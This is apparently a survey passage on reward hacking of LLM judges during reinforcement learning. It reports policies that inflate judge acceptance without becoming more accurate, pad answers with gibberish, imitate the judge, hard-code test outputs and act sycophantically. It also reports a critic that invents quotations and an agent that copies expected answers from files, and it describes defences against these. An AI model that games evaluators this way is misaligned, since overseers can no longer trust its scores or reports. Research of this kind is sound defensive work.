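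Even a panel's verdict can depend on whether it is given rubrics. When the three models compared answers to medical questions using the rubrics, they preferred the policy trained on gpt-oss-120b to the original model on 85.8% of questions. Without the rubrics, the same three models preferred the original model on 78.4%. They rated the trained policy's answers as more complete, by about one point on a seven-point scale, but as less accurate, less relevant and far less concise.

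The rubrics help explain the reversal. About 90% of their weight went to including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% to avoiding errors or unwanted content. The policy could therefore raise its reward by writing longer answers with more claims, some of them wrong. A reference judge using the same rubrics would have scored the policy as steadily improving.

Mahmoud and colleagues compared the panel with medical and scientific experts on single criteria and found that it agreed with them about as much as experts agree with one another. They did not ask experts to choose between the two policies' answers, so the panel may have been wrong when it judged without the rubrics rather than with them. They also acknowledge that the panel may fail in the same ways as the judges it checks. Tasks with known answers avoid this difficulty, because a program can count correct answers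 regardless of any claims in the rest of the text.

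## Experiments where the right answer is known

Some experimenters train policies on problems with known answers, which they hide from the judge and use only to measure accuracy. If the judge accepts more of the policy's answers while accuracy stays level or falls, the policy is exploiting the judge's mistakes. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) uses a stricter test, counting reward hacking only when acceptance rises and correctness falls. Wan and colleagues ran a similar test for agents by comparing judges with checking programs.

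### Answers that become more convincing

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained Qwen3 models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The policy wrote four answers to each problem and judged them without seeing the solution, and Zhou used these verdicts to form the preference pairs for DPO. After two rounds, a four-billion-parameter policy judged 94% of its answers to 1,319 test problems correct, up from 72%, while its true accuracy stayed at about 20%.

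When Zhou used the judge from before training, it accepted 65% of the original policy's wrong answers and 89% of the trained policy's, so the judge had not simply become more lenient. The trained policy's wrong answers were shorter on average and neatly laid out, with errors in the arithmetic.

A model of this size normally does far better on GSM8K. Zhou kept its accuracy low by making it answer in a short fixed format without extended reasoning. With accuracy $a$, a share $f$ of wrong answers accepted and a share $m$ of correct answers rejected, the difference between the pass rate and the accuracy is

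$$\text{gap} = (1-a)\,f - a\,m \;\le\; 1-a.$$

This limit follows mostly from arithmetic, since a pass rate can't exceed 100%, although Zhou calls it falsifiable. It still explains why the damage depends on the policy's accuracy. When the policy could reason at length, it got 84% of a related set of problems right, and the gap was only 9 points.

In a control experiment, Zhou rewarded correct answers instead of accepted ones. The gap hardly changed, so the judge's verdicts caused the inflation, but accuracy rose by only three points. Training this short could teach the policy little under any reward, so the flat accuracy alone doesn't show that the judge's verdicts were useless.

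Judges that were not used in training also accepted many of the wrong answers. A Llama judge accepted 57% of them, up from 48% before training, and a Gemma judge accepted 92%, up from 76%. When Zhou required Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges to all agree, they still accepted an average of 65% of the wrong answers over three training runs, up from 44%. Even judges from different developers shared these mistakes, which supports the concern about reference judges.

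Zhou's judge could solve 93% of these problems on its own, but it still accepted 72% of the trained policy's wrong answers when prompted to recompute the answer and reject the policy's answer if in doubt. When it had to write down its own answer before comparing, it accepted 1.2%. Seeing a proposed answer evidently biased it. In a training run where the reward came from a judge that solved each problem without seeing the policy's answer, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, but the policy's accuracy still didn't rise.

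This method needs a judge that can solve the task and an answer short enough to match. Zhou tested it on programming problems, picking the answer the judge rated highest out of 16. Writing a solution first reduced an eight-billion-parameter judge's gap from 38 to 23 points, but increased a 1.7-billion-parameter judge's gap from 59 to 64 because most of that judge's own solutions were wrong. For a task such as the hotel booking, the judge would have no short answer of its own to compare.

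When Zhou repeated the experiment with a Gemma policy, the policy exploited the judge in three of five runs, raising the judge's pass rate without becoming more accurate. The pass rate was not inflated in the other two runs.

### Twelve pairings of policy and judge

Zhou used the policy as its own judge, while Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, used separate judges with frozen weights. Wang first trained the policies, Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on 2,000 worked solutions. Wang then trained them on other GSM8K problems using GRPO, with no KL penalty, for 150 to 250 steps. Each judge read the problem and the solution and answered "Yes" or "No" to whether the final answer was correct. Its relative confidence in "Yes" set the reward. Wang prompted the judges without fine-tuning them, and they wrote no rationale.

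To measure how far a policy had fooled its judge, Wang compared the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted, $f$, with the share it accepted before training, $f_0$:

$$h = \frac{f - f_0}{1 - f_0}.$$

If the judge accepts 22% of wrong answers at first and 54% later, $h$ is $0.32/0.78 = 0.41$. The table gives the results for all 12 pairings. AUC again measures how reliably the judge scores correct answers above wrong ones. The policies started at 33% and 61% accuracy.

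| Judge | Policy | AUC before training | Answers accepted, start and step 150 | Accuracy at step 150 | Steps until $h$ = 0.3 | Average $h$, steps 101–150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.5B | 0.740 | 68%, 100% | 9% | 14 | 0.98 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.5B | 0.844 | 57%, 91% | 25% | 17 | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.5B | 0.885 | 47%, 58% | 33% | 49 | 0.37 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.5B | 0.762 | 60%, 91% | 11% | 19 | 0.83 |
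| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.5B | 0.842 | 60%, 88% | 30% | 23 | 0.67 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.5B | 0.759 | 62%, 100% | 2% | 13 | 0.99 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.5B | 0.829 | 59%, 94% | 21% | 17 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.5B | 0.677 | 78%, 99% | 43% | 17 | 0.97 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.5B | 0.808 | 69%, 90% | 59% | 23 | 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.5B | 0.873 | 66%, 78% | 61% | 45 | 0.41 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.5B | 0.697 | 65%, 93% | 44% | 34 | 0.80 |
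| Qwen3-0.6B | 1.5B | 0.702 | – | 47% | 18 | 0.98 |

Acceptance rose in all 11 pairings for which Wang recorded it. The largest gain in average held-out accuracy for any pairing, at any point in training, was 0.037, which is about one standard error for 200 test problems. Accuracy fell steeply under several weaker judges.

Wang then trained the same policies with a reward for correct answers. The 1.5-billion-parameter policy gained 0.054 (95% interval 0.013 to 0.096). The smaller policy gained 0.022, which could be chance, so its failure to improve under the judges may be due more to the short training than to the judges. Even for the larger policy, the contrast between correct-answer and judge rewards is clear only when the judge is weak. The larger policy ended at 61% with the seven-billion-parameter Qwen judge and about 65% with the correct-answer reward, a small difference on 200 problems.

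The answers produced during training could have given a developer a much better impression than the held-out test did. Their accuracy rose in 11 of the 12 pairings, once from 23% to 47%. These answers were sampled at random, while the held-out test used the policy's most likely wording throughout. Wang checked four pairings after 50 training steps and found that training had mostly concentrated the random samples on answers the policy already favoured. With the three-billion-parameter Qwen judge, for example, the larger policy's sampled answers became 23 points more accurate, but its most likely answers improved by only 3.5 points, within the margin of error. The same happened early in training when the reward was for correct answers. This helps anyone who samples from the model, but the policy learned little new mathematics.

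Most of the wrong answers that the judges accepted contained ordinary mistakes. In one problem, Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. The policy correctly worked out 5, 8 and 28, then wrote that 5 + 8 + 28 = 31. The correct total is 41, but the seven-billion-parameter judge accepted the answer with a score of 0.82. Among 220 accepted answers that Wang examined, the first error was a wrong plan in 127, an arithmetic slip in 54 and a misread quantity in 28. In at least one case, the judge had accepted a similar wrong answer before training began, so training only had to increase the frequency of mistakes that the judge already missed.

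### Accuracy can rise before it falls

Other policies have learned a great deal from a judge that had no access to the correct answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2026) trained an untuned four-billion-parameter Qwen model on GSM8K, using the model's own probability of "Yes" to the question "Is the answer correct?" as the reward. Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost exactly as it did with a reward for correct answers. Wang's policies had already learned the expected style from worked solutions, so they had less to gain even from a perfect reward. Much of the Qwen model's early gain probably came from training that brought out an ability it already had.

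When Rentschler and Roberts continued training for much longer, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The answers filled with empty assurances that the result had to be correct. Averaging the verdicts of four models didn't prevent the collapse. Showing the judge the correct answer on 1% of the problems largely prevented it, which suggests that a few reliable labels can help considerably.

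Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, found the same rise and fall with much more capable models. The policy was a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and the problems were like those in a competition for strong school students. The policy's accuracy peaked at 72.6%, compared with 77.3% for a policy rewarded for correct answers, and then declined while the judge's score rose. The judge could solve only 66.7% of the problems itself, so training on its scores temporarily raised the policy's accuracy above the judge's own.

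The larger policy found cruder tricks than Wang's small ones. It inserted commentary that imitated the judge, in about 90% of its answers by 30% of the way through training and in almost all of them by 60%. Meanwhile the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial, although its weights never changed. The policy had found text that made the judge check less. (The main subject of the paper is debate, in which a second model criticises each answer.)

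### The judge's quality or its lead over the policy

Two accounts could explain why policies exploit some judges sooner and more deeply than others. The gap account attributes this to the difference in ability between judge and policy. Kenton and colleagues write that the problem "worsens precisely when the judge is weaker than the policy". Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, likewise model successful oversight as depending on the abilities of both the overseer and the system it oversees. The judge account attributes it mainly to the judge's own quality, whichever policy it faces. If the gap account is right, a judge that works well for today's policy will become inadequate as the policy improves, even if the judge gets no worse.

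Making a judge worse can't settle the matter. When Kenton and colleagues stopped their judge from reasoning and limited it to fewer than fifty words, the policy exploited it faster, but this lowered the judge's quality and its lead over the policy at the same time. Wang instead compared pairings in which the judge with the larger lead was the less accurate one. The measure of the lead was

$$\text{gap} = \operatorname{logit}(\text{judge's AUC}) - \operatorname{logit}(\text{policy's accuracy}), \qquad \operatorname{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

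The three-billion-parameter Qwen judge has a gap of 2.4 over the smaller policy, and the seven-billion-parameter judge has a gap of about 1.5 over the larger one. Under the gap account, $h$ should therefore take at least as long to reach 0.3 with the smaller judge. It took 17 steps with the smaller judge and 45 with the larger, and $h$ later averaged 0.82 and 0.41, respectively. In a second comparison that Wang had also chosen in advance, $h$ again reached 0.3 sooner with the judge that had the larger gap, after 14 steps rather than 23.

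These comparisons don't depend much on the exact formula. The prediction would reverse only if the policy's accuracy were weighted less than about a fifth as much as the judge's AUC in one pair, and less than about a third as much in the other. The gap would then mostly reflect the judge's quality.

Across all 12 pairings, the evidence is less decisive. The later level of $h$ had a rank correlation of −0.69 with the judge's AUC (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14) and −0.30 with the gap (−0.80 to 0.34). For the number of steps until $h$ reached 0.3, the correlations were 0.51 and 0.15, and both intervals include zero. The intervals for the differences between the correlations also reach zero, so Wang can't formally distinguish between the two accounts. The two accounts are hard to tell apart with only two policies, because the gap is then the judge's AUC on a different scale minus one of two constants.

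The gap account is also most plausible when the judge is clearly weaker than the policy, and Wang has the least evidence about such judges. Only one judge, Qwen3-0.6B, was smaller than its policy, and it solved nearly as many of the test problems (58.5%, compared with the policy's 61%). The policy fooled it about as fast as it fooled the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen judge.

Evidence from other experiments is mixed. Gao and colleagues found that a larger policy didn't over-optimise more than a smaller one, but they note that this contradicts some of their other internal findings. Raychev and colleagues found that larger policies peaked earlier under their reasoning judges, which fits the gap account, but those results depend on a reference judge.

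A judge's size is a poor substitute for measuring its quality. Within each model family, the larger judge was harder to fool, but among judges with seven or eight billion parameters, the smaller policy's average $h$ ranged from 0.37 for Qwen to 0.85 for OLMo. AUC on the policy's starting answers was a better guide than size. It correctly ranked three judges that Wang had held back for a blind test, though a random ranking would be correct one time in six.

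AUC doesn't show which errors a policy can exploit. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) studies this by taking a program that checks every reasoning step exactly and degrading it in a chosen way. The experimenters can then trace damage in training to a particular property of the checker.

Wang's experiments used only small policies, one kind of school mathematics and one prompt, with two to four training runs per pairing. They also used only prompted judges, so the link between AUC and resistance to exploitation may not hold for fine-tuned ones.

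### Fine-tuned judges that see the correct answer

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested how fine-tuning affects judges that have an easier job. These judges, called verifiers, see the correct answer and only have to decide whether the policy's answer means the same. In mathematics, rule-based programs usually do this. Over 99% of the answers that such programs accepted in the researchers' tests were correct, but the programs also rejected correct answers written in an unexpected form, such as 45° instead of π/4. One widely used program rejected 5% to 12% of correct answers, depending on the dataset.

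The researchers therefore had a model review the answers that the rules rejected. They fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier on about 20,000 of its own judgements that matched GPT-4o's. On the rejected answers, its precision rose from 68% to 73% and its recall from 49% to 62%.

They then used GRPO to train a seven-billion-parameter Qwen policy with different verifiers. The table shows the best checkpoint's average score on six mathematics benchmarks, except in the last row, which is for a test of graduate-level science. General-Verifier is another fine-tuned model with 1.5 billion parameters, from a different project.

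| Training problems | Rules only | Rules and untuned verifier | Rules and their fine-tuned verifier | Rules and General-Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR, mathematics | 55.0 | 57.3 | 55.6 | 57.0 |
| Skywork-OR1, mathematics | 58.7 | – | 55.5 | 60.6 |
| WebInstruct-Verified, general science | 41.4 | – | 35.9 | 45.0 |

Fine-tuning made the verifier more accurate but worse as a source of rewards. On DeepScaleR, the verifier and GPT-4o, which both saw the correct answers, gave similar rewards for about 450 iterations. Then the verifier's rewards rose sharply, while GPT-4o's eventually fell steeply. The policy had learned to answer with a single character, such as an opening brace, or with long stretches of gibberish. The table reports the best checkpoints, so it leaves out most of the later collapse.

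These results don't show that fine-tuning always makes a judge easier to exploit. General-Verifier was more accurate still, and policies trained with it outperformed those trained with the rules on all three sets of problems. The policy also failed to exploit xVerify, a fine-tuned verifier that gives its verdict without a rationale. xVerify's reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout. Huang and colleagues recommend such verifiers because a policy can't steer reasoning that the verifier never writes. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, policies did exploit every non-reasoning judge, but those judges assessed open-ended answers without a correct one for comparison.

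Testing verifiers with known tricks only roughly predicted what would happen in training. Huang and colleagues submitted 13 kinds of worthless answer to each verifier. xVerify accepted almost none of them. The team's own fine-tuned verifier accepted gibberish 10.6% of the time, compared with 20.8% for the untuned version, yet the policy learned to use gibberish only against the fine-tuned one. The team suggests that its policies were too weak to exploit the untuned verifier. That doesn't explain why the same starting policy learned the trick against the verifier that accepted it less often, so chance in which answers the policy tried may have played a part.

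Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* that both specially trained judges and leading proprietary models sometimes accepted answers with no content, such as a lone colon. Retraining judges on similar cases brought the rate of this error close to zero.

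## Attempts to keep a judge reliable during training

Developers can train a judge to resist a known trick, as Zhao and colleagues did with answers that contain only a colon. But in a long training run, the policy keeps finding new tricks. Liu and colleagues observed reward hacking despite KL penalties and detailed rubrics, and they conclude that developers need to keep improving a judge while policies train against it. Most attempts to do this have used scalar reward models or tasks with checkable answers, so they provide only indirect evidence about generative judges for agents.

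### Retraining a reward model on its own failures

REFORM, a method that Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, describe, uses a reward model to search for its own mistakes. To find bad answers that score well, they first train a language model on preference data with the labels reversed, so that it writes answers people would reject. At each position in an answer, a program takes this model's most likely next tokens and picks the one that maximises

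$$r(x, y_{<i}, y_i) + \alpha \log \pi_{-}(y_i \mid x, y_{<i}),$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score for the text so far, $\pi_{-}$ is the probability under the badly behaved model, and $\alpha$ sets how much fluency counts. The result should be a bad answer that the reward model overrates. A mirror-image search, with a well-behaved model and a preference for low scores, finds good answers that the reward model underrates.

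The researchers ran the search on the 5% of training pairs that the reward model ranked most confidently. They kept the variants that reversed the ranking, added them to the data with the correct labels, and trained a new reward model from scratch. This enlarged the training data by only 10%.

The tests used two datasets about helpful and harmless answers, and mainly a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model. On average, padding the test answers, repeating harmful phrases or misspelling harmful words misled the new reward model less than the original one, though the new model did slightly worse with capitalised words. On unaltered pairs, accuracy fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other. Each dataset had 512 test pairs, so these drops amount to three and nine pairs and could be due to chance.

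Policies trained on the new reward model wrote slightly less harmful answers, as rated by Gemini. But the researchers stopped the PPO training early, so the experiment doesn't show how reliable the new reward model stays under long optimisation. The model will have failures of its own, and Pathmanathan and Huang acknowledge that their search can't find them all.

The search would also take a lot of compute with a generative judge. Comparing ten candidate tokens at each of 200 positions takes 2,000 scores for one answer. A scalar model can produce these fairly quickly, but a judge that writes a rationale for each score would be slow.

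### Training a detector against an attacker

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, leave the reward model unchanged and train two other models around it. One is a language model called the Hacker, which learns to earn high scores by any means. The other is the Auditor, a small classifier that reads the reward model's internal activations and estimates the probability $A$ that an answer is genuinely good. Apart from a KL penalty, the Hacker's reward is

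$$R + \lambda \log A,$$

where $R$ is the reward model's score and $\lambda$ is a weight. The Hacker therefore does best with answers that fool both the reward model and the Auditor. The Auditor trains on the Hacker's latest answers and on a store of older ones that it had failed to catch, so that it doesn't forget earlier tricks.

Some of the Hacker's high-scoring answers are simply good, and labelling them as exploits would mislead the Auditor. The researchers therefore select exploits with the score

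$$S = (1 - C)\,G.$$

$G$ measures how much more reward the Hacker's answer gets than the answer people preferred. $C$ compares directions in the reward model's activations, and is high if the Hacker's answer differs from the rejected answer in the same way the preferred answer does. A high $S$ means that the Hacker's answer outscored the preferred one for unusual reasons.

After this contest, the researchers freeze the Auditor and train an ordinary policy with the reward

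$$R_{\text{gated}} = R \cdot A^{\gamma}.$$

In one test, genuine answers and exploits had almost the same average reward, 0.91 and 0.89, but the Auditor gave them average probabilities of 0.89 and 0.21. With $\gamma = 2$, an answer with a probability of 0.89 keeps 79% of its reward, and one with a probability of 0.21 keeps 4%. The formula works only with positive scores, because multiplying a score of −2 by 0.04 would raise it to −0.08, rewarding the exploit.

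The table compares this method with other remedies on an eight-billion-parameter Llama policy. Sycophancy here means giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees. Gaming means passing visible unit tests without solving the problem, for instance by hard-coding the expected outputs.

| Training | Sycophancy | Helpfulness score | Gaming of tests | Hidden tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 44.8 | 3.8% | 31.6% |
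| PPO, no remedy | 67.6% | 79.2 | 56.9% | 37.1% |
| PPO with a KL penalty | 53.8% | 70.1 | 43.7% | 34.8% |
| Average of several reward models | 49.8% | 66.9 | 40.6% | 36.5% |
| Reward model retrained on the Hacker's answers | 43.1% | 70.4 | 32.3% | 36.8% |
| Auditor | 36.4% | 78.6 | 18.4% | 38.4% |

Retraining the reward model on the Hacker's answers achieved almost four fifths of the Auditor's reduction in sycophancy and almost two thirds of its reduction in gaming, so much of the benefit comes from having an attacker look for failures. The rest is more likely due to information in the activations that the single score loses. Beigi and colleagues instead credit the Auditor's continuous checking, since retraining is a one-time fix. But the Auditor is also frozen during policy training, so a policy could learn to get around it just as it could a retrained reward model.

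The Auditor may also miss kinds of exploit that were absent from its training data. When Beigi and colleagues trained it on sycophancy and tested it on overlong answers, or the reverse, its AUC was 0.75 to 0.77. When they trained it on either of these and tested it on the gaming of tests, or the reverse, its AUC was only 0.55 to 0.62, little better than guessing. The method also requires access to the reward model's activations, which a developer who pays for verdicts from a proprietary judge doesn't have. An open generative judge would provide that access, but Beigi and colleagues worked only with scalar reward models.

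### A critic with an outside check

A frozen detector can become outdated as the policy changes. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RLAC*, therefore train a critic alongside the policy. The critic reads an output and proposes one specific point on which it probably fails, such as a date in a biography or an input that would break a program. An outside validator checks that point. If the output does fail, the critic earns 1 and the policy 0, and otherwise the rewards are reversed. The researchers write the goal as

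$$\max_{\pi} \min_{c} \; \mathbb{E}\big[R(x, y, c)\big],$$

where $R$ is 1 if the output $y$ passes the check $c$. A perfect critic would find an error whenever there was one, so only a completely correct output would earn a reward. In the hotel example, the critic might propose checking whether the room is refundable, and a program could look up the booking. A confident report from the agent would not affect that check.

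Wu and colleagues first tested this on short biographies, using FactScore, a program that compares claims with Wikipedia, as the validator. When an eight-billion-parameter Qwen policy wrote eight-sentence biographies, the share of correct facts rose from 65.3% to 88.9%. Training with FactScore checking every fact reached 86.7% and needed about 439,000 checks, compared with 77,000 for the tested method. Training on a scalar reward model reached 72.3%. FactScore also measured the final results, so part of the gain may reflect adaptation to its mistakes.

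The researchers froze the critic in some runs to find out whether it has to keep learning. In the programming experiment, 42.3% of the frozen critic's proposed tests exposed a real error at first, but 33.9% did three rounds later. The share stayed above 39% for the critic that kept training. The frozen critic had also begun to repeat minor variations of earlier tests, which supports the researchers' view that the policy had learned to avoid what the critic tested for. The share could also have fallen because the policy was making fewer errors.

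Training the critic made little difference to the finished policies. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the policy solved 93.3% with the trained critic and 92.1% with the frozen one, a difference of two problems. On biographies by a four-billion-parameter policy, the frozen critic led to a slightly higher share of correct facts, 82.5% against 81.7%. Wu and colleagues call this advantage superficial because the policy achieved it by writing less. Its biographies contained an average of 17.8 correct facts and 3.8 wrong ones, compared with 21.6 and 4.8 with the trained critic. Which result is better depends on how much a reader minds errors compared with omissions.

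The validator matters much more. When the researchers replaced its results with random labels, the share of correct facts fell to 60.7%, below the 61.9% before training. A critic can reduce the number of checks by choosing what to check, but it can't replace them. If the only available validator is another language model, the policy and the critic can both learn to exploit that model's mistakes.

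### Debate before a judge

Many tasks have no validator. In the mathematics experiment described in the previous section, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind used a critic without a validator. In their debate setup, the policy writes a solution, a critic argues that it is wrong, and the frozen judge reads both and decides whether the final answer is correct. The judge gives eight verdicts. If six of them favour the solution, the policy receives a reward of 0.75 and the critic receives 0.25. One model plays both the policy and the critic, with different prompts, and learns from both roles.

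With a critic, the policy's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one, and stayed near its peak for much longer. The higher peak closes 45% of the gap to the policy rewarded for correct answers. Kenton and colleagues consider staying near the peak more important than the two extra points, since a developer without known answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

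Some of the delay in reward hacking may come from reduced solver training rather than from the debate. To keep the two-player training stable, the researchers cut the learning rate by three quarters, and only about half of each batch trained the policy to solve problems. After the same number of steps, the policy had therefore received much less training as a solver than in the run without a critic.

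The experiment with the weakened judge, which could not reason before its verdict, tests the debate itself more closely. The judge's verdicts stayed accurate longest when the policy could also write a rebuttal, for less time with only a critique, and for the least time with neither. With the rebuttal, the policy was nearly as accurate as it had been under the stronger judge with only a critique. Adding a rebuttal did not help the stronger judge further.

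The critic's prompt told it to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did, but the reward for winning soon led it to attack them anyway. With the stronger judge, it learned to point out skipped steps and quibble over ambiguous wording. With the weakened judge, it made up quotations from the solution and falsely claimed that the policy had misread the problem, and the judge often accepted these claims. The policy still learned to solve more problems, presumably because correct solutions were harder to attack than wrong ones.

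In preliminary experiments without a word limit, the critic won almost every debate by writing at length. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this, but they also stop a critic from explaining a subtle error properly. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will usually end with the critic fooling the judge unless developers restrict the players. They report that the critic in a similar project by Wells and colleagues learned to win through spurious objections.

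Kenton and colleagues are most concerned about judges weaker than the policy, and they expect debate to help there because the critic improves along with the policy. However, they tested only a modest gap. The policy's accuracy on the problems started slightly below the judge's and ended about eight points above it, and both models belong to the same family.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tested debate on programming and puzzle tasks without training the debaters. Adding a critic raised weak judges' F1 scores by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings and made no difference in the other two. The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked its claims instead of summarising them. Improving the policy helps meet the first condition, but whether the claims are checked depends on the judge.

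The judge also limited progress in another of Kenton and colleagues' tests. They used the correct answers to train the critic, first to classify solutions as right or wrong and then to convince the judge of the truth. The critic learned to classify well but improved slowly at convincing the judge, which the researchers attribute to a judge that was hard to sway or to noisy feedback.

Debate with a frozen critic did no better than training without a critic, which agrees with the evidence from *RLAC* that a fixed critic loses its value. The policy exploited the judge faster when the judge compared two solutions than when it saw only one.

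In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues warn that policies and evaluators trained together can adapt to each other and develop the same blind spots. This seems especially likely when one model plays both roles. If it can't recognise an error, it will make that error as the solver and overlook it as the critic.

### Averaging several reward models

A simpler idea is to average the scores of several reward models, in the hope that when one scores an output too highly, the others won't. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) tested such ensembles both for reinforcement learning and for picking the best of several answers. Ensembles reduced over-optimisation compared with single reward models. Those built from separately pretrained language models worked better than those whose members differed only in the random seed for fine-tuning. Some reward hacking remained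 in every case, because all the members made similar errors.

Suppose the score from model $i$ is the true quality $r^*$ plus a bias $b$ that all the models share and an independent error $\varepsilon_i$. The average of $k$ models is then

$$\bar{r} = r^* + b + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \varepsilon_i.$$

If the independent errors have a standard deviation of 1, averaging four models reduces it to 0.5 and averaging sixteen reduces it to 0.25. Averaging doesn't reduce the shared bias. If every model overrates confident reports by 0.5, so does the average, and a policy can still get a higher reward by writing them. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that, as the ensemble grows, the best policy under it approaches the best policy for the average reward, including any shared bias.

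Ensembles remove random errors, which do less harm in training than consistent ones. This is consistent with two findings. Averaging verdicts did not save the policies that Rentschler and Roberts trained, and majority votes among judges of agent runs helped only a little. In the comparison by Beigi and colleagues, an ensemble cut sycophancy by 18 percentage points but also reduced the policy's helpfulness by 12 points. An ensemble also multiplies the computation needed for each reward by its number of members.

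### Choosing a checker for each task

Several models may share a weakness in mathematics that a short program doesn't have. *RLAR* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore chooses how to score each task. An agent based on GPT-5 reads the task, a reference answer and the policy's output, then looks for a suitable scoring tool in a library. If there isn't one, the agent either searches the public repository Hugging Face for a reward model with fewer than ten billion parameters or writes a program, such as one that extracts the final number from a solution or runs code on test cases. The system checks each new tool before adding it to the library.

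The researchers trained two policies with eight billion parameters on a mixture of mathematics, programming, translation and conversation. The table gives average scores across all tests.

| Source of reward | Llama policy | Qwen policy |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 37.8 | 29.1 |
| Best single scalar reward model | 31.7 | 35.1 |
| Skywork critic, 8B | 34.1 | 39.1 |
| GPT-5 as judge | 39.9 | 45.9 |
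| Checkers chosen by the researchers | 33.6 | 44.4 |
| Tools chosen by the agent | 41.7 | 47.2 |

The paper's headline gains of 10% and 62% are relative to the untrained policies. The gains over using GPT-5 as the judge were 1.8 and 1.3 points. The larger advantage is lower compute use. An 80-step training run used 23.7 million GPT-5 tokens instead of about 120 million, and 72 GPU hours instead of 288.

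The table also compares a small fine-tuned judge with a large proprietary one as sources of reward. The Skywork critic did well for its size on JudgeBench, but policies trained on its verdicts scored about six or seven points lower than those trained on GPT-5's. Training with the critic made the Llama policy worse than it was before. The comparison somewhat favors GPT-5, which also graded the conversations and part of the translation test. But the critic's policies also did much worse on school mathematics, where a program compared the numbers. A judge trained for general comparisons may be a poor fit for this mixture of tasks.

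Some of the large differences reflect formatting more than ability. The tests for GSM8K and another mathematics dataset required different markers around the final answer. All three Qwen policies trained on scalar reward models used the other dataset's marker for both, and scored zero on GSM8K. Feng and colleagues call this format hacking, though the reward models may just have failed to penalise the wrong marker. The untrained Qwen policy scored 32% on GSM8K, and much of its rise to 93.7% with the agent's tools probably came from learning to use the right format.

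Output length is a clearer sign of a judge's bias. Policies trained on GPT-5's verdicts wrote outputs 43 to 48% longer than those from policies trained with the agent's tools.

Choosing one suitable model also worked better than averaging many. On 400 problems from RewardBench 2, the best single reward model passed 87.2%, compared with 90.4% when GPT-5.1 chose a model for each problem. Averaging the top two models gave a pass rate of 87.4%, but this fell to 77.9% with the top ten and 51.5% with the top fifty. Part of this decline may come from the test, which an average passed only if it scored the best answer far enough above the other three. Mixing models with different scales could therefore cause a failure even when the ranking was right.

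The approach depends on having good checkers. For conversation, the agent still has to pick a reward model, which has the usual weaknesses. It also relies on publishers' descriptions of their own models, and Feng and colleagues note that a misleading description could exploit this. They left generative reward models out of the library and did not test multi-step agent tasks.

### Checks that the judge can't overrule

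*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) reports on several months of running automatic improvement loops in a business setting, mostly for reviewing contracts and compliance documents. The optimiser in these loops rewrites an agent's prompt but does not change the model's weights. It keeps a new prompt if the score improves, so it can exploit a faulty judge much as reinforcement learning can.

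One optimisation loop was meant to improve a judge by rewriting its prompt so that its ratings of code came closer to reference ratings. The optimiser replaced the whole rubric with a placeholder, so the judge's output contained no ratings and the surrounding program filled in a default of 3 out of 5 for everything. Because the reference ratings were fairly close to 3, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the loop selected the placeholder as the best version.

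Agents also exploited their judges. On a set of 47 contract cases, an agent with access to files found earlier results and copied the expected answers, which gave it a perfect score. Without that access, the same agent passed 68.1% of the cases. In another loop, the optimiser filled the agent's explanations with terms that the judge rewarded. The judge went from accepting 23.1% of the explanations to accepting 80.0%, although the agent had not become any better at finding problems.

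Wahi also measured how well a judge's tuning carries over to new cases. After tuning on 15 code directories, the judge gave exactly the reference rating on 80% of them, but on only 51.9% of the full set of 54. Senior engineers had rated 15 of the directories, and a model calibrated on their ratings had labelled the other 39. If the 15 tuning directories are the ones the engineers rated, the judge matched 12 of the engineers' ratings and 16 of the model's 39, or 41%. Overfitting and the change of labeller may both have contributed to the drop, but their effects can't be separated using these figures.

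Four rounds of rewriting the rubric did not improve exact agreement, which went from 46.3% to 42.6%. Requiring the judge to write its rationale before its score, with the rubric unchanged, raised agreement to 51.9%. This gain of five directories out of 54 is weak evidence, but it is consistent with other results that favour reasoning first.

Wahi's remedy is to treat the judge as an adviser. Fixed program checks examine every proposed change, and the judge can't approve a change they reject. The checks limit the size of each edit, block instructions to read files or run commands, and confirm that the new prompt still produces output in the required format. After a change passes, the program reruns the evaluation and undoes the change if the score drops. Wahi also withholds a separate set of test cases from the optimiser.

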